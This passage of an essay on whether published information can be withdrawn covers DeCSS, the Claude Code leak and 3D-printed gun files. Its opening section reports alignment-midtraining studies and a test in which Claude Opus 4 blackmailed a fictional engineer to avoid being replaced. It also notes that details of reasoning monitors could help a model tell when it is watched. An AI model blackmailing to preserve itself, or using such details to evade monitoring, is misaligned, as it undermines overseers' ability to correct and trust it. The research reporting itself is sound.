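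OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a much larger model, about the size of its earlier o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the three copies differed in the expected order, but by less than the small models had. In realistic conversations, the copies trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as the third, and on tasks where the models acted by themselves, the three showed no clear difference on average. The researchers suggest that any text about misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent to a model and help it learn good conduct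 later. They also say that the models may simply have become better at noticing when they were being tested.

Anthropic's researchers, however, blame such text for a real failure. In tests published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, so when a test asked it to act by itself, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. As evidence, they report that the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and that training on documents about Claude's principles and stories of admirable AIs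 cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

This shows that good stories help, but not that bad ones caused the blackmail. To show that, the researchers would have had to remove the bad stories from the corpus and train a new model, which would be very expensive for a model of that size. They also attribute the blackmail partly to a gap in the safety training, which Anthropic could close without asking anyone to stop writing about dangerous AI.

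Later training can also override what a model has learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a model chose crews for imaginary trading ships. After training on documents that praised profit, it picked the most profitable crew 92% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) in its later training with examples that put a set of rules ahead of profit, the rate fell to 46%. A model that had learned from documents to follow the rules was even easier to turn towards profit. If the same holds for other motives, a developer can correct a bad motive learned from the web with a little well-chosen training, but cannot count on a good one to survive careless training.

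Together these experiments give little reason to keep general warnings about AI private, but specific technical information may be different. Tice and colleagues point out that a detailed account of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when they are watching. Shevlane and colleagues worry that a test published online will end up in a training corpus, so that later models pass it without being any safer. Developers can filter such material out of their own corpora while leaving it online for people to read.

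## What it means for information to be beyond recall

When developers filter a warning out of their training corpora, it is still online, and if the recall claim is right, nobody can take it back. Being beyond recall may mean that a copy still exists somewhere, that a particular person can still find it, that someone remembers what it said, or that the law no longer protects it. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

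In an invented example, an employee of a paint company posts its 40-page recipe for ship paint on a forum one evening, and the host deletes the post the next morning. Three readers have saved the file, but only on private laptops, so a rival manufacturer who starts looking a week later finds nothing. A fourth reader saved nothing and has forgotten the quantities, but she remembers that the paint contains powdered glass, which may be the most useful fact in the recipe. The company still owns the copyright in the text, but a court might have to decide whether a night on a public forum ended its trade secret.

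If the recipe were for a poison, the company's legal rights would matter much less than whether a poisoner could find the file or ask the reader who remembers the recipe.

### Counting copies

In a simple model, a removal effort deletes each of n copies with probability r, independently of the rest. At least one copy then survives with probability 1 − rⁿ. For any r below 1, this probability approaches 1 as n grows.

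| Copies | Chance that at least one survives if removal works 95% of the time | Success rate needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 10 | 40% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.95% |

If there are 100 copies, an effort that misses one copy in 20 will almost certainly fail to remove them all, and an effort that misses one in 2,000 still has a 5% chance of failing.

In practice, copies are seldom independent. If one host holds 90 of the 100 copies and deletes either all of them or none, and ten other hosts hold one copy each, only 11 separate decisions matter, and the chance that at least one copy survives falls from 99% to 43%. Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, sampled 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages. The typical address had seven dated copies there,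 all controlled by the Internet Archive.

For a given average rate of compliance, removing every copy is less likely when some holders are less willing to comply than others. If ten people hold copies and each independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that at least one copy survives is about 40%. If nine always comply and the tenth refuses half the time, the average is still 95%, but the chance that a copy survives rises to 50%.

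People also make new copies while others are being deleted. Suppose takedowns delete 30 of every 100 copies each week. If people make 20 new copies for every 100, the total shrinks by 10% a week, and 100 copies fall to less than one in about ten months. If people make 40, the total grows by 10% a week and doubles in just over seven weeks. A takedown that becomes news, as in the Streisand effect, can raise copying from the lower rate to the higher one.

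Material is sure to die out eventually only if copies are removed at least as fast as they are made. When copying is faster, all the copies may still disappear by chance if there are only a few. If each copy gives rise to new ones at rate b and disappears at a lower rate d, then under the standard model of random births and deaths, the chance that all n copies die out is (d/b)ⁿ. If b is 40 and d is 30, a single copy dies out 75% of the time, but ten copies all die out only about 6% of the time. Removal is therefore most likely to succeed in the first hours, before the first few copies have multiplied.

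### The Darknet paper

The best-known argument that efforts to stop copying will fail is about songs, films and computer programs. Four Microsoft researchers made it in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2002). They used "darknet" to mean any way of passing digital files around, including friends lending each other CDs.

One unlocked copy of a widely distributed work can supply everyone who wants it, however strong the locks on the other copies, if three assumptions hold. The assumptions are that some recipients will have the work in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and it interests them, and that fast connections link those people. *DarkNet* (2002), a commentary from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, called this "break once, infringe anywhere" and said that independent security experts had believed it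 for years.

The assumption that someone will obtain an unlocked copy has held up well. Biddle and colleagues pointed to DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs, which had spread across websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such a program. EFF, a digital-rights group that opposes copy protection, reported that customers were still getting round the locks in 2008, the year online music shops largely gave them up. A document posted openly has no lock to break, so the assumption holds for it from the start. But Biddle and colleagues were writing about works that reach thousands or millions of people. They set aside military, industrial and personal secrets, so their argument doesn't show that a file with 20 readers is beyond recall.

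People copy a work only if it interests them, and even then they may not pass it on. On Gnutella, a file-sharing network that ran without a central server, most files came from a tiny fraction of the computers, because many users downloaded without sharing anything. Biddle and colleagues saw that this gave lawyers a small set of targets. Napster, an earlier service, had a different weakness, since it kept the index of everyone's files on its own machines. A court ordered it to block certain searches and then to police the whole network, and its users left as the library shrank. Biddle and colleagues expected that if courts closed every network with a public index, sharing would continue among overlapping groups of friends. That would work very well for a hit song, which some friend is bound to have, but a paper on an obscure toxin might not be on anyone's disk.

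In 2002, most people still used slow modems, and only the determined downloaded films. Slow connections are no longer an obstacle. In *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026), the anti-piracy company MUSO's count of visits to pirate sites, 97% of visits for television were for streaming. Slow connections never mattered much for text, because a one-megabyte document took less than two and a half minutes to download over a 2002 modem.

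Courts never closed all the public networks. MUSO counted 185.6 billion visits to pirate sites in 2025, which supports the prediction that sharing would survive legal attack. But total visits were down 14% from 2024, and visits for music were down 40%, which MUSO credits to licensed streaming services. Biddle and colleagues had advised sellers to compete with the darknet on convenience and price, and in music that seems to have worked. A single visit can fetch thousands of tracks, so MUSO's figures don't show that fewer pirated songs exist. They suggest that sharing shrank because people had less reason to want copies. That remedy isn't available for dangerous information, because nobody can offer a convenient legal substitute to someone who wants to poison people.

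### Most pages disappear without help

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) measured link rot, the gradual failure of links as pages move or vanish. Pew used Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, to sample about 90,000 pages for each year from 2013 to 2023, and tried to open them in October 2023. Of the pages from 2013, 38% were gone. Across all the years, 25% were gone, with 16% on sites that still worked and 9% on sites that had disappeared. Pew counted a page as gone only if it returned one of nine error codes, so these figures exclude pages whose address still worked but whose content had changed.

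Pew also followed nearly 5 million tweets from the spring of 2023 for up to three months. By the end, 18% were no longer public, usually because the account had closed, gone private or been suspended. Half of those disappeared within six days of posting. But 6% of the whole sample disappeared and later came back, perhaps because their owners had made their accounts public again.

Garg and colleagues found that only 35% of the 27.3 million web addresses they studied still worked in 2023. Among those whose lifespan they could estimate, half had stopped working within 2.3 years. The front pages of sites lasted a median of 8.8 years, compared with 1.3 years for pages deeper inside. Instructions posted in a forum thread would be on one of the deeper pages.

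Usually nobody destroyed these pages on purpose. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) describes the Pakistan Embassy's school in Tehran, whose old website was lost when the school moved to a new web address, about two years after the writer finished there. Upkeep seems to help pages last. In *The Dawn of Today's Popular Domains* (2017), a study of 18 years of the archived German web, 73% of the addresses on shopping sites disappeared within a year, while university pages tended to last. Even so, *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) estimates that about 27% of addresses on German university sites turn over each year, a rate that would replace half of them in a little over two years.

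### Dead addresses and lost pages

Information can survive after its address stops working. Every page that Pew counted as lost had been stored at least once, because Pew took its sample from Common Crawl's store. *pew research on link rot* (2024) points out that Common Crawl exists to deliver pages in bulk to researchers, whereas the Internet Archive delivers single pages to readers. A page can therefore survive in Common Crawl's store even if ordinary readers cannot find it.

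Pages also move. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009) cites a study from 2000 which found that between 23% and 53% of the web addresses in computer science papers no longer worked. After a partly manual search, the researchers in that study found all but 3%, presumably because someone had cared enough about the rest to put them elsewhere.

The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looked for Pew's pages in the Wayback Machine. Of the general pages from 2013, 38% were dead, and the Wayback Machine had copies of about two-fifths of those. Roughly 23% of the pages therefore had neither a working address nor a copy there, though a smaller archive may have some of them. The Archive did the same for 88,000 outside links in *New York Times* articles from 2013. A similar share, 40%, were dead, but only about 2% had neither a working address nor a copy in the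 Wayback Machine.

The difference between 23% and 2% is what one would expect if attention leads people and archives to make copies, but it probably overstates the effect. The Archive sampled links from *Times* pages that were already in the Wayback Machine, and admits that links on such pages are more likely to have been saved too. Pages that a newspaper links to may also have been well known already.

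### Neglected files and wanted files

The Darknet paper and the studies of link rot describe different material, so they disagree less than they seem to. When nobody is making new copies of a page, even slow losses will eventually eliminate it, and one forgotten hosting bill may be enough. Deletion could not keep up with the millions of people copying hit songs.

People who try to remove something are usually dealing with material that somebody wants to keep online. The typical page in Pew's sample had no such defender, so the loss of 38% of those pages over ten years is weak evidence about the chances of removing a file that people are fighting over. New copies of such a file are much more likely to appear as old ones disappear.

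A dangerous file, such as a long technical document on a retired professor's web page, may go months without a visitor, and what Biddle and colleagues say about hit songs hardly applies to it. Publicly warning about it could change that within a day, because some of the people who found the file through the warning would save and share copies, making it harder to recall.

Waiting for such a file to disappear on its own is also unsafe. Pew found that 62% of web pages from 2013 were still online ten years later, and a page may be copied into an archive at any time before it disappears.

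Even a quiet deletion may leave private copies behind. If 40 people opened the professor's document and one in 20 visitors saves what they open (an invented rate), the chance that at least one person saved a copy is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The professor cannot delete that copy. But if its owner saved it out of habit and has forgotten it, the copy may be lost when their laptop fails or is discarded.

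## Two attempts to withdraw code: DeCSS and Claude Code

In 1999 the film industry tried to withdraw DeCSS, a short program that, unlike a forgotten document on a professor's web page, had thousands of people determined to keep it. In 2026 Anthropic tried to withdraw half a million lines of its own code for Claude Code.

### How DeCSS got out

Studios began selling films on DVD in 1997. A system called CSS scrambled the data on each disc, and a player needed secret numbers, called keys, to unscramble it. Manufacturers received keys under a licence that required them to keep the keys secret, and no licensed player ran on Linux, a free operating system popular with programmers. Months before DeCSS appeared, users of the technology site Slashdot were discussing how to break the system. The California Court of Appeal's decision in *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) quotes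 one who urged others to download code that was already out and pass it on, so that it would remain available even if using it proved illegal. Another remarked that programmers who have seen a method "don't have a 'forget' button for their brains".

In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online took apart a licensed Windows DVD player and extracted its keys. They used the keys in DeCSS, a program that copies a film from a DVD to a hard drive without the scrambling. According to *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, Johansen was apparently trying to build a DVD player for Linux. The program appeared online on 6 October in a form that computers could run but people could hardly read. The readable source code followed about three weeks later, and programmers could then study it, shorten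 it and translate it into other programming languages.

The studios' lawyers learned of DeCSS on 25 October. Between 4 and 23 November they sent 66 letters to website operators and hosts, and about 25 of the sites came down. By 27 December the industry had counted at least 118 web pages, in 11 American states and 11 countries, that had carried the program or linked to it, and about 93 of them still did. In the copy model of the previous section, material spreads whenever people copy it faster than hosts delete it, and the letters got copies deleted far too slowly to stop the spread.

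### The New York case

The industry went to court twice, under different laws. In New York, eight studios sued in January 2000 under a part of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act that bans distributing technology designed mainly to bypass the locks on copyrighted works. This ban let the studios target the program itself, whereas the act's takedown procedure covers copies of the sender's own work, and DeCSS contained no film.

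The most stubborn defendant was Eric Corley, who publishes *2600*, a magazine for hackers. He had posted DeCSS in November at the end of an article about it, and told the court that leaving out the code would have been like "printing a story about a picture and not printing the picture". In January Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered the defendants to stop posting the program until the trial. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000) records that they obeyed, but linked to more and more sites that still offered it, which they called "electronic civil disobedience".

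Two of the defendants settled, and Corley lost at trial. In August 2000 Kaplan barred him from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. The defence had argued that an order would be futile because the program was already widely available. Kaplan replied that accepting this argument would encourage anyone facing an injunction to persuade others to break the same law and then cite their violations as a defence. He also hoped the ruling would put others on notice.

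Kaplan compared the spread of DeCSS to an epidemic. Closing a poisoned well ends the outbreak it caused, but finding the first patient does little to stop a disease that passes from person to person. He thought a pirate printing press resembled the well, because shutting down the press stops the supply of illegal books. DeCSS resembled the contagious disease, because anyone who used it to unlock a film could pass the film on to others, who could do the same. The comparison explains why Congress would want to stop such a program before anyone copies a film with it. But it also suggests that closing one website after the spread has begun will not do much, so the case for the order has to rest on deterrence and on refusing to reward lawbreakers.

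The appeals court upheld the judgment in November 2001. It accepted that computer code is a form of speech, but held that the government could restrict what the code does when someone runs it.

### The California case

The DVD Copy Control Association, which licenses CSS, had meanwhile sued in California on 27 December 1999, claiming that DeCSS contained its trade secrets. A trial judge granted an injunction in January 2000 for a reason much like the one Kaplan later gave. He wrote that if posting a secret online destroyed it, thieves would post what they had taken as quickly and widely as possible.

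In 2004 the California Court of Appeal reversed him. Under its test, a posting too obscure or brief to reach potential competitors does not necessarily end a trade secret. That would probably help the paint company in the earlier example, whose recipe spent one night on a forum. DeCSS had spread much further. By early November 1999 online news sites were telling readers they could download it free, and hundreds of sites had posted it by the time the association sued. The court concluded that CSS might already have lost its status as a trade secret, in which case an order against disclosing it would have no secret to protect.

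The court also had no evidence of when the defendant, Andrew Bunner, had put the program on his site. If he posted it after it had become common knowledge, he had disclosed no secret. The judges stressed that they were ruling on a limited record and not deciding the whole case, which the association had already tried to drop. The outcome troubled them because an anonymous or penniless person can destroy a valuable secret and leave its owner with no one to collect damages from.

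The New York injunction against DeCSS survived because the law against tools that break copy protection applies no matter how many people already have the tool. Trade-secret law protects only information that is still secret, so a trade-secret claim could fail once the code had been widely copied.

### Shirts, poems and a prime number

The lawsuits provoked people into making more copies. On 28 December 1999, the day of the first California hearing, protesters handed out diskettes and fliers at the courthouse. Others made T-shirts with parts of the code on the back or ran contests for the best way to spread it.

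David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, collected versions of the descrambling method in an online gallery, which became an exhibit in the New York case. The versions included a description in plain English, a song and a long poem in haiku. He argued that no clear line separates a program from a description of it, so a court that bans a program has no obvious place to stop.

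In 2001 Phil Carmody turned the code into a prime number. A computer stores any file as a string of digits, which can be read as a single number. Carmody took a compressed copy of a descrambling program and added characters to the end, which the decompression software ignores, until the number was prime. It has 1,401 digits. A mathematician could publish it as a curiosity about primes, and anyone with the right software could unpack it and run the program.

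These protests probably added little to piracy, since hardly anyone copied a film by typing in code from a T-shirt. They did show that a short method can be published in forms that a search for the original file would not find. Programmers eventually reduced the descrambling code to a few lines. Bostrom's distinction between data and ideas is hard to apply to code that short, because a determined reader could almost memorise it.

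### The AACS key

High-definition discs used a newer lock called AACS. In early 2007 a member of an online forum found a 32-character key that helped unlock the discs then on sale. That April the organisation that licenses AACS began demanding that websites remove the key. On 1 May Digg, a site where users voted for news stories, deleted posts that contained it and closed some accounts. Users responded by filling the front page with the key, and Digg stopped deleting the posts that night. Many people who did not own a high-definition disc printed or posted the key that week, a clear example of the Streisand effect.

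The industry could replace this key, though, which it had been unable to do with CSS after DeCSS. Discs issued later that month needed a new key, so the old one was useless for them. Hackers soon published the new key as well.

### What the studios won

Programs that do the same job as DeCSS are still easy to find. VLC, a free media player, plays DVDs without a CSS licence. Norway prosecuted Johansen, and its courts acquitted him twice in 2003.

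The studios had more success against companies. 321 Studios sold software for copying DVDs until American courts ruled against it in 2004, and it closed that summer. In 2008 RealNetworks released RealDVD, which saved a film to a computer but locked the copy so that the owner could not pass it on. The studios sued, a judge stopped the sales, and the company gave up the product in 2010. As a result, shoppers could not buy a legal DVD copier from a large American company. Even Linux distributors mostly leave out software that unlocks DVDs, so their users have to install it separately.

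Some of this caution would have existed without the DeCSS lawsuits, because the 1998 act was already in force and companies' lawyers knew about it. The New York judgment showed that courts would enforce the act, and later plaintiffs could cite the judgment.

This helped the studios a lot, because they lost little if a few enthusiasts copied films, so long as most customers found it too much trouble. It would help much less against a recipe for poison, because no reputable company wants to sell one and the people willing to hunt for it are the ones to worry about.

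### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, days after the draft about Mythos became public, Anthropic accidentally included an internal debugging file in an update to Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. The archive held the tool's full source code, almost 2,000 files. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, found it quickly, and within hours people had copied the code across GitHub, where programmers store and share their projects.

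Anthropic blamed human error. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that someone had made a mistake in one of the manual steps of the release, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard (*Claude Code leak*, 2026). A post on X that appeared to link to the code drew more than 30 million views.

The archive contained the software that surrounds Anthropic's models but not the models themselves. That software controls what information a model receives, which tools it may use, and how it turns a request into a series of actions. The archive also revealed dozens of apparently finished but unreleased features, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away.

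### Eight thousand repositories

Anthropic sent copyright notices to GitHub, which disabled about 8,100 repositories, the folders that hold a project's files. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) explains that many were legitimate forks, or personal copies, of Anthropic's own public repository. People often make forks to suggest changes. Within hours Anthropic narrowed its demand to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub could restore the rest.

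Of the 8,100 repositories in its first demand, Anthropic still wanted 97 removed, or about 1.2%. The figure of 8,100 counts repositories, although the title of Jenkins' article and reports that rely on it give it as the number of notices. One notice can cover many repositories. By Jenkins' figures, GitHub received only 2,661 notices in 2025, and they affected 47,288 repositories, almost 18 per notice.

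GitHub had a rule meant to prevent such sweeps. In *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), it promised to stop automatically disabling every fork of a project and to disable only those that the notice explicitly included. This protects fork owners only if the sender has checked their forks.

### A rewrite before sunrise

A rewritten version was already on its way before anyone removed the copies. Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer and heavy user of Claude Code, describes the night of the leak in instructkr's *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (2026), the project's GitHub page. He woke at 4 a.m. to a flood of messages, and his girlfriend worried that Anthropic might take legal action against him just for having the code on his machine. So he used OpenAI's Codex, a rival AI programming tool, to rewrite the core of Claude Code from TypeScript into Python, and published the result before sunrise as Claw Code.

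By Jin's account, the prospect of enforcement alone prompted a version that is harder to remove than the leaked files. This differs from the Streisand effect, which works through publicity. Anthropic could hardly have avoided it by staying quiet, since Jin was already nervous about enforcement.

Jin calls Claw Code a "clean-room" rewrite that copies none of Anthropic's source. In a traditional clean room, one group of programmers studies the original and describes what it does, and a second group that has never seen the original writes new code from that description. Jin describes a looser process on his own page. He says that he had studied the leaked code, and that one session covered everything from reading the original's structure to producing a working Python version. He also says that the leaked files are "no longer" part of the repository, which implies that they once were, and admits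 that the Python version did less than the original.

### Why copyright struggles with a rewrite

Copyright protects the particular way someone has written something but leaves others free to use the ideas and methods. Photocopying a cookbook infringes its copyright, but learning to make the soup and describing it in new words does not. Translating a novel line by line requires the author's permission, and so would translating a program line by line, but writing a program that does the same job in its own way does not.

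A computer can find an exact copy in a moment. To judge a rewrite, somebody has to compare two programs that may have no line in common and decide how much of the first program's structure the second has taken. GitHub's staff can't do this when a notice arrives. Rewriting half a million lines used to take so much work that few people would attempt it, but Jin produced a partial version in part of a night.

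It is also unclear whether Anthropic owns the copyright at all. Jenkins cites reports that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. American courts have refused copyright to works made by a machine alone, and the U.S. Copyright Office refuses it where the system, rather than a person, determines the traditional elements of authorship. Anthropic's programmers presumably chose, directed and corrected what the tool wrote, but nobody knows how much of that is enough. If it was not enough, exact copies of the machine-written parts would have been as lawful as the rewrite, at least under copyright law, and the takedown notices would have had no basis for those parts.

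If Anthropic does own the code, a court would still have to decide whether an AI system that has just read the original can count as a clean room. Jin could also claim fair use, which permits some copying without permission. In *Google v. Oracle* the Supreme Court let Google reuse the commands of Oracle's Java software so that programmers could apply their existing skills on a new system. Jenkins doubts that Claw Code is as transformative and leans towards treating it as derived from Anthropic's work. The rewrite also competes with a product Anthropic sells. On 30 April, a month after the leak, she noted that no one had tested these questions in court and that Claw Code was still online. She adds that, according to Jin, the AI company xAI had given him credit to use its models, which "greatly helped" with the rewrite.

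### How popular the rewrite was

Jenkins describes Claw Code as the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history, as does Heise's *Claude Code Leak*. The project's own page makes a similar claim, that it reached 50,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, in two hours, faster than any repository before it. A later version of the page makes the same claim about 100,000 stars.

GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) instead calls OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, the fastest-growing project in the site's history. OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars in late August 2026, nine months after it began. Both claims could be true if Claw Code grew faster at first and OpenClaw grew more over a longer period, but the two-hour figure comes only from Claw Code's promoters.

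The totals are better established. Star History's tracking page *ultraworkers/claw-code* (2026) gives Claw Code 191,900 stars and 109,900 forks on 19 May, which placed it 23rd on GitHub. By then it was gaining only 89 stars a week, so nearly all the interest had come in the first few weeks. Stars are an imperfect measure of interest because people can inflate the counts, as *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) warns, although nothing suggests that anyone did so here. Even if half of the forks were made idly, there would be more than 500 copies of the rewrite for every repository in Anthropic's narrowed notice.

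### What was left to protect

| | DeCSS | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| First demands for removal | Four weeks after release | Within days |
| Legal tool | Trade-secret law; the ban on tools for breaking locks | Copyright takedown notices |
| Who decided | Judges, after hearing both sides | GitHub, on Anthropic's word |
| Result | About 25 of 66 sites removed it within weeks; one court order lasted | 97 repositories targeted, and some 8,000 others disabled by mistake |
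| Other protection | Control over who could sell players | Control over access to Claude |

Anthropic acted far faster than the studios and had a much larger effect on exact copies, but the code also spread faster. DeCSS took weeks to reach a hundred or so known pages, while the Claude Code files spread across GitHub in hours. Acting quickly also made Anthropic's takedown less accurate. A judge would probably have asked why the owners of 8,000 other repositories had to lose access to them.

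The studios could still control the market for players after they lost control of the method. Anthropic was in a similar position, since people pay for Claude Code largely to use the models behind it, and those had not leaked. Even users of the rewrite need paid access to some company's model, though not necessarily Anthropic's, according to UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, a later copy of the project's page. The leaked code also loses value as Anthropic releases new versions. The plans for unreleased features would go out of date fastest, but they were also the hardest part of the leak to withdraw, because a competitor needed to read them only once.

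A laboratory that accidentally published a method for making a pathogen more dangerous would have no market to control, and the method would not go out of date in a few months. The laboratory could use copyright to remove its own document, but not to stop anyone from describing the same steps in different words.

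## Files for 3D-printed guns

Anthropic's leaked code will be out of date within a few years, but a file for 3D printing a gun stays useful for as long as people own 3D printers. American governments have been trying to control one set of these files since 2013.

### The Liberator

A 3D printer follows a computer file to build an object from thin layers, usually of plastic. On 6 May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group led by Cody Wilson, a law student at the University of Texas, published the files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that fires a single shot. It was the first printable gun whose design became widely available online. Within two days people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times. The US State Department then told the group to take them down. The group did so, but other people had already posted copies elsewhere.

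If somebody deliberately kept one in every thousand downloaded files, there were 100 private copies before the government acted. The downloads are poor evidence of a Streisand effect, because they came before the attempt at suppression and after a launch that Wilson had publicised himself. The government's demand also came too late to withdraw the idea, since anyone who read the news that week knew that a desktop printer could make a working pistol and could try to design a better one.

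The State Department relied on its arms export rules, which covered technical information about weapons as well as the weapons themselves. The rules treated giving such information to a foreigner as exporting it. Foreigners can read a public website, so on this theory Wilson needed a licence to post a gun file even if he meant it only for Americans.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the government was requiring a license for speech. The courts refused to let it post the files while the case continued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, gave a reason close to the recall claim. If the company published and the government later won, the files would stay online for good, whereas a publisher wrongly silenced could still publish afterwards. The argument is strong for files that nobody has released, but the Liberator files had already been circulating for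 three years.

### The settlement and the states

In July 2018 the State Department unexpectedly settled with Defense Distributed, giving it permission to publish and paying it almost $40,000. A spokeswoman said the Justice Department had expected to lose on free-speech grounds. More than 20 state attorneys general challenged the deal, and on 31 July Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked it.

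The publishers replied that the files were already online. Lasnik did not accept that this made a new release harmless, because a file that a skilled searcher can find in a remote corner of the internet is less accessible than one on a well-known public website. In November 2019 he ruled that the government had broken the law by changing its position without proper notice or reasons.

The government then moved most civilian guns from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's. The new rules required a licence to post ready-to-print gun files openly online. The states thought this too weak, and Lasnik blocked the change for gun files in March 2020. A federal appeals court lifted his order in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. The Commerce rules still restrict open posting but do not stop anyone from sending files to Americans inside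 the country.

### New Jersey's law

New Jersey restricted the files without relying on export rules. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a federal appeals court's opinion, recounts that the state's attorney general threatened Defense Distributed with legal action in July 2018, and that the files were off the company's website by the end of the month. From August to November, the company mailed the files to customers on memory sticks and cards. In November, the state made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, or certain gun parts, to anyone in New Jersey who is not a licensed manufacturer. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* adds that a 2022 amendment made this a more serious offence, which now carries five to ten years in prison.

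The ban applies wherever the sender is. Defense Distributed put its files back on its website in 2020, but now screens visitors and turns away people abroad and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. It is still suing to overturn the law.

### Whether a gun file is speech

In February 2026 three judges of the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, unanimously dismissed the company's case. Writing for them, Krause agreed with earlier courts, including the one in the DeCSS case, that computer code can count as speech, but held that a court cannot assume it does. The First Amendment does not cover code that only performs a function and that nobody uses or intends to use to express anything. She borrowed a law professor's comparison that robbing a bank may be an excellent way to teach people how to rob one, but the Constitution does not protect the robbery as a lesson.

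Under her test, a court has to ask what kind of code is involved, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. A design that one engineer sends to another for criticism might pass, while the same design sent to a printer might not.

The court never applied this test to the gun files, because the company had not explained what they were. Its complaint listed file formats and called some of the files "mere information stores" that do nothing by themselves. That description makes the files look more like speech, but it also makes it harder to see how sharing them would break a law about programming printers. The court could not tell whether the files "concerning" the Liberator contained the pistol's design or its history.

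The court left open whether these files are speech and, if they are, whether New Jersey's law would survive. Advocates on both sides have claimed that it decided more. Everytown Law, part of a gun-control organisation, says the decision confirmed that the Constitution does not prevent states from restricting such files. Edwards (2026), writing for a gun-rights website in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, says the court held that "pure code" is not protected. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, provided they can show that it expresses something.

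The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group that sued alongside the company, complained in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) that the dismissal rested largely on technicalities. The complaint has some merit, but the trial judge had told the plaintiffs which facts were missing and invited them to try again, and they declined. The Third Circuit refused a rehearing in April. In August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates is covered automatically, and according to Edwards the Court has told New Jersey to respond by 26 October. A single justice can prompt such a request, so the Court may still decline the case.

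### From files to printers, plastic and parts

While the courts considered New Jersey's law, six states passed laws in 2026 on printed guns or guns without serial numbers, according to News From The States: Colorado, Maine, New Jersey, New York, Virginia and Washington. Some of these laws limit the distribution of gun files, and others are meant to stop printers from making gun parts. A proposal in Minnesota failed.

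Attention has moved towards physical goods because anyone can copy a file for free and post it anonymously from anywhere, while printers and plastic come from companies with addresses, bank accounts and reputations. Film studios had the same advantage when they sued companies that sold DVD copiers.

New York's law, signed in May 2026, requires a panel of experts to work out how a printer could check each design against a library of gun parts and refuse to print any that are too similar. Fortune (2026) reports that the requirement will not begin before 2029. California followed in September with a weaker law. *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) explains that nothing happens until ASTM International, which writes industrial standards, publishes a standard for the blocking technology. The state must then find that the standard shows blocking to be feasible, write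 its own rules within two years and wait another year. If ASTM has published no standard by July 2029, the state can stop looking for one and the requirement may never take effect. Printers that people already own are exempt.

A law-review note, *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, expects manufacturers to add the technology everywhere if the two large states require it, which assumes that it works. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, quoted in TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing*, says there is "no world" in which it does. Designers can alter a file until it no longer resembles anything in the library, and many gun parts look like ordinary tubes, brackets and levers.

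Gun parts are also rare among the things people print, so even an accurate detector could block mostly harmless objects. Suppose that printers in one state make a million objects a month, of which 100 are gun parts, and that the detector classifies 99% of gun parts and 99% of harmless objects correctly (all invented figures). It would catch 99 gun parts and wrongly block about 10,000 harmless objects, so only about one blocked job in 100 would involve a gun. Being blocked would infuriate someone printing a harmless bracket. It would also show someone making a gun that this version of the file had failed, and they could try another.

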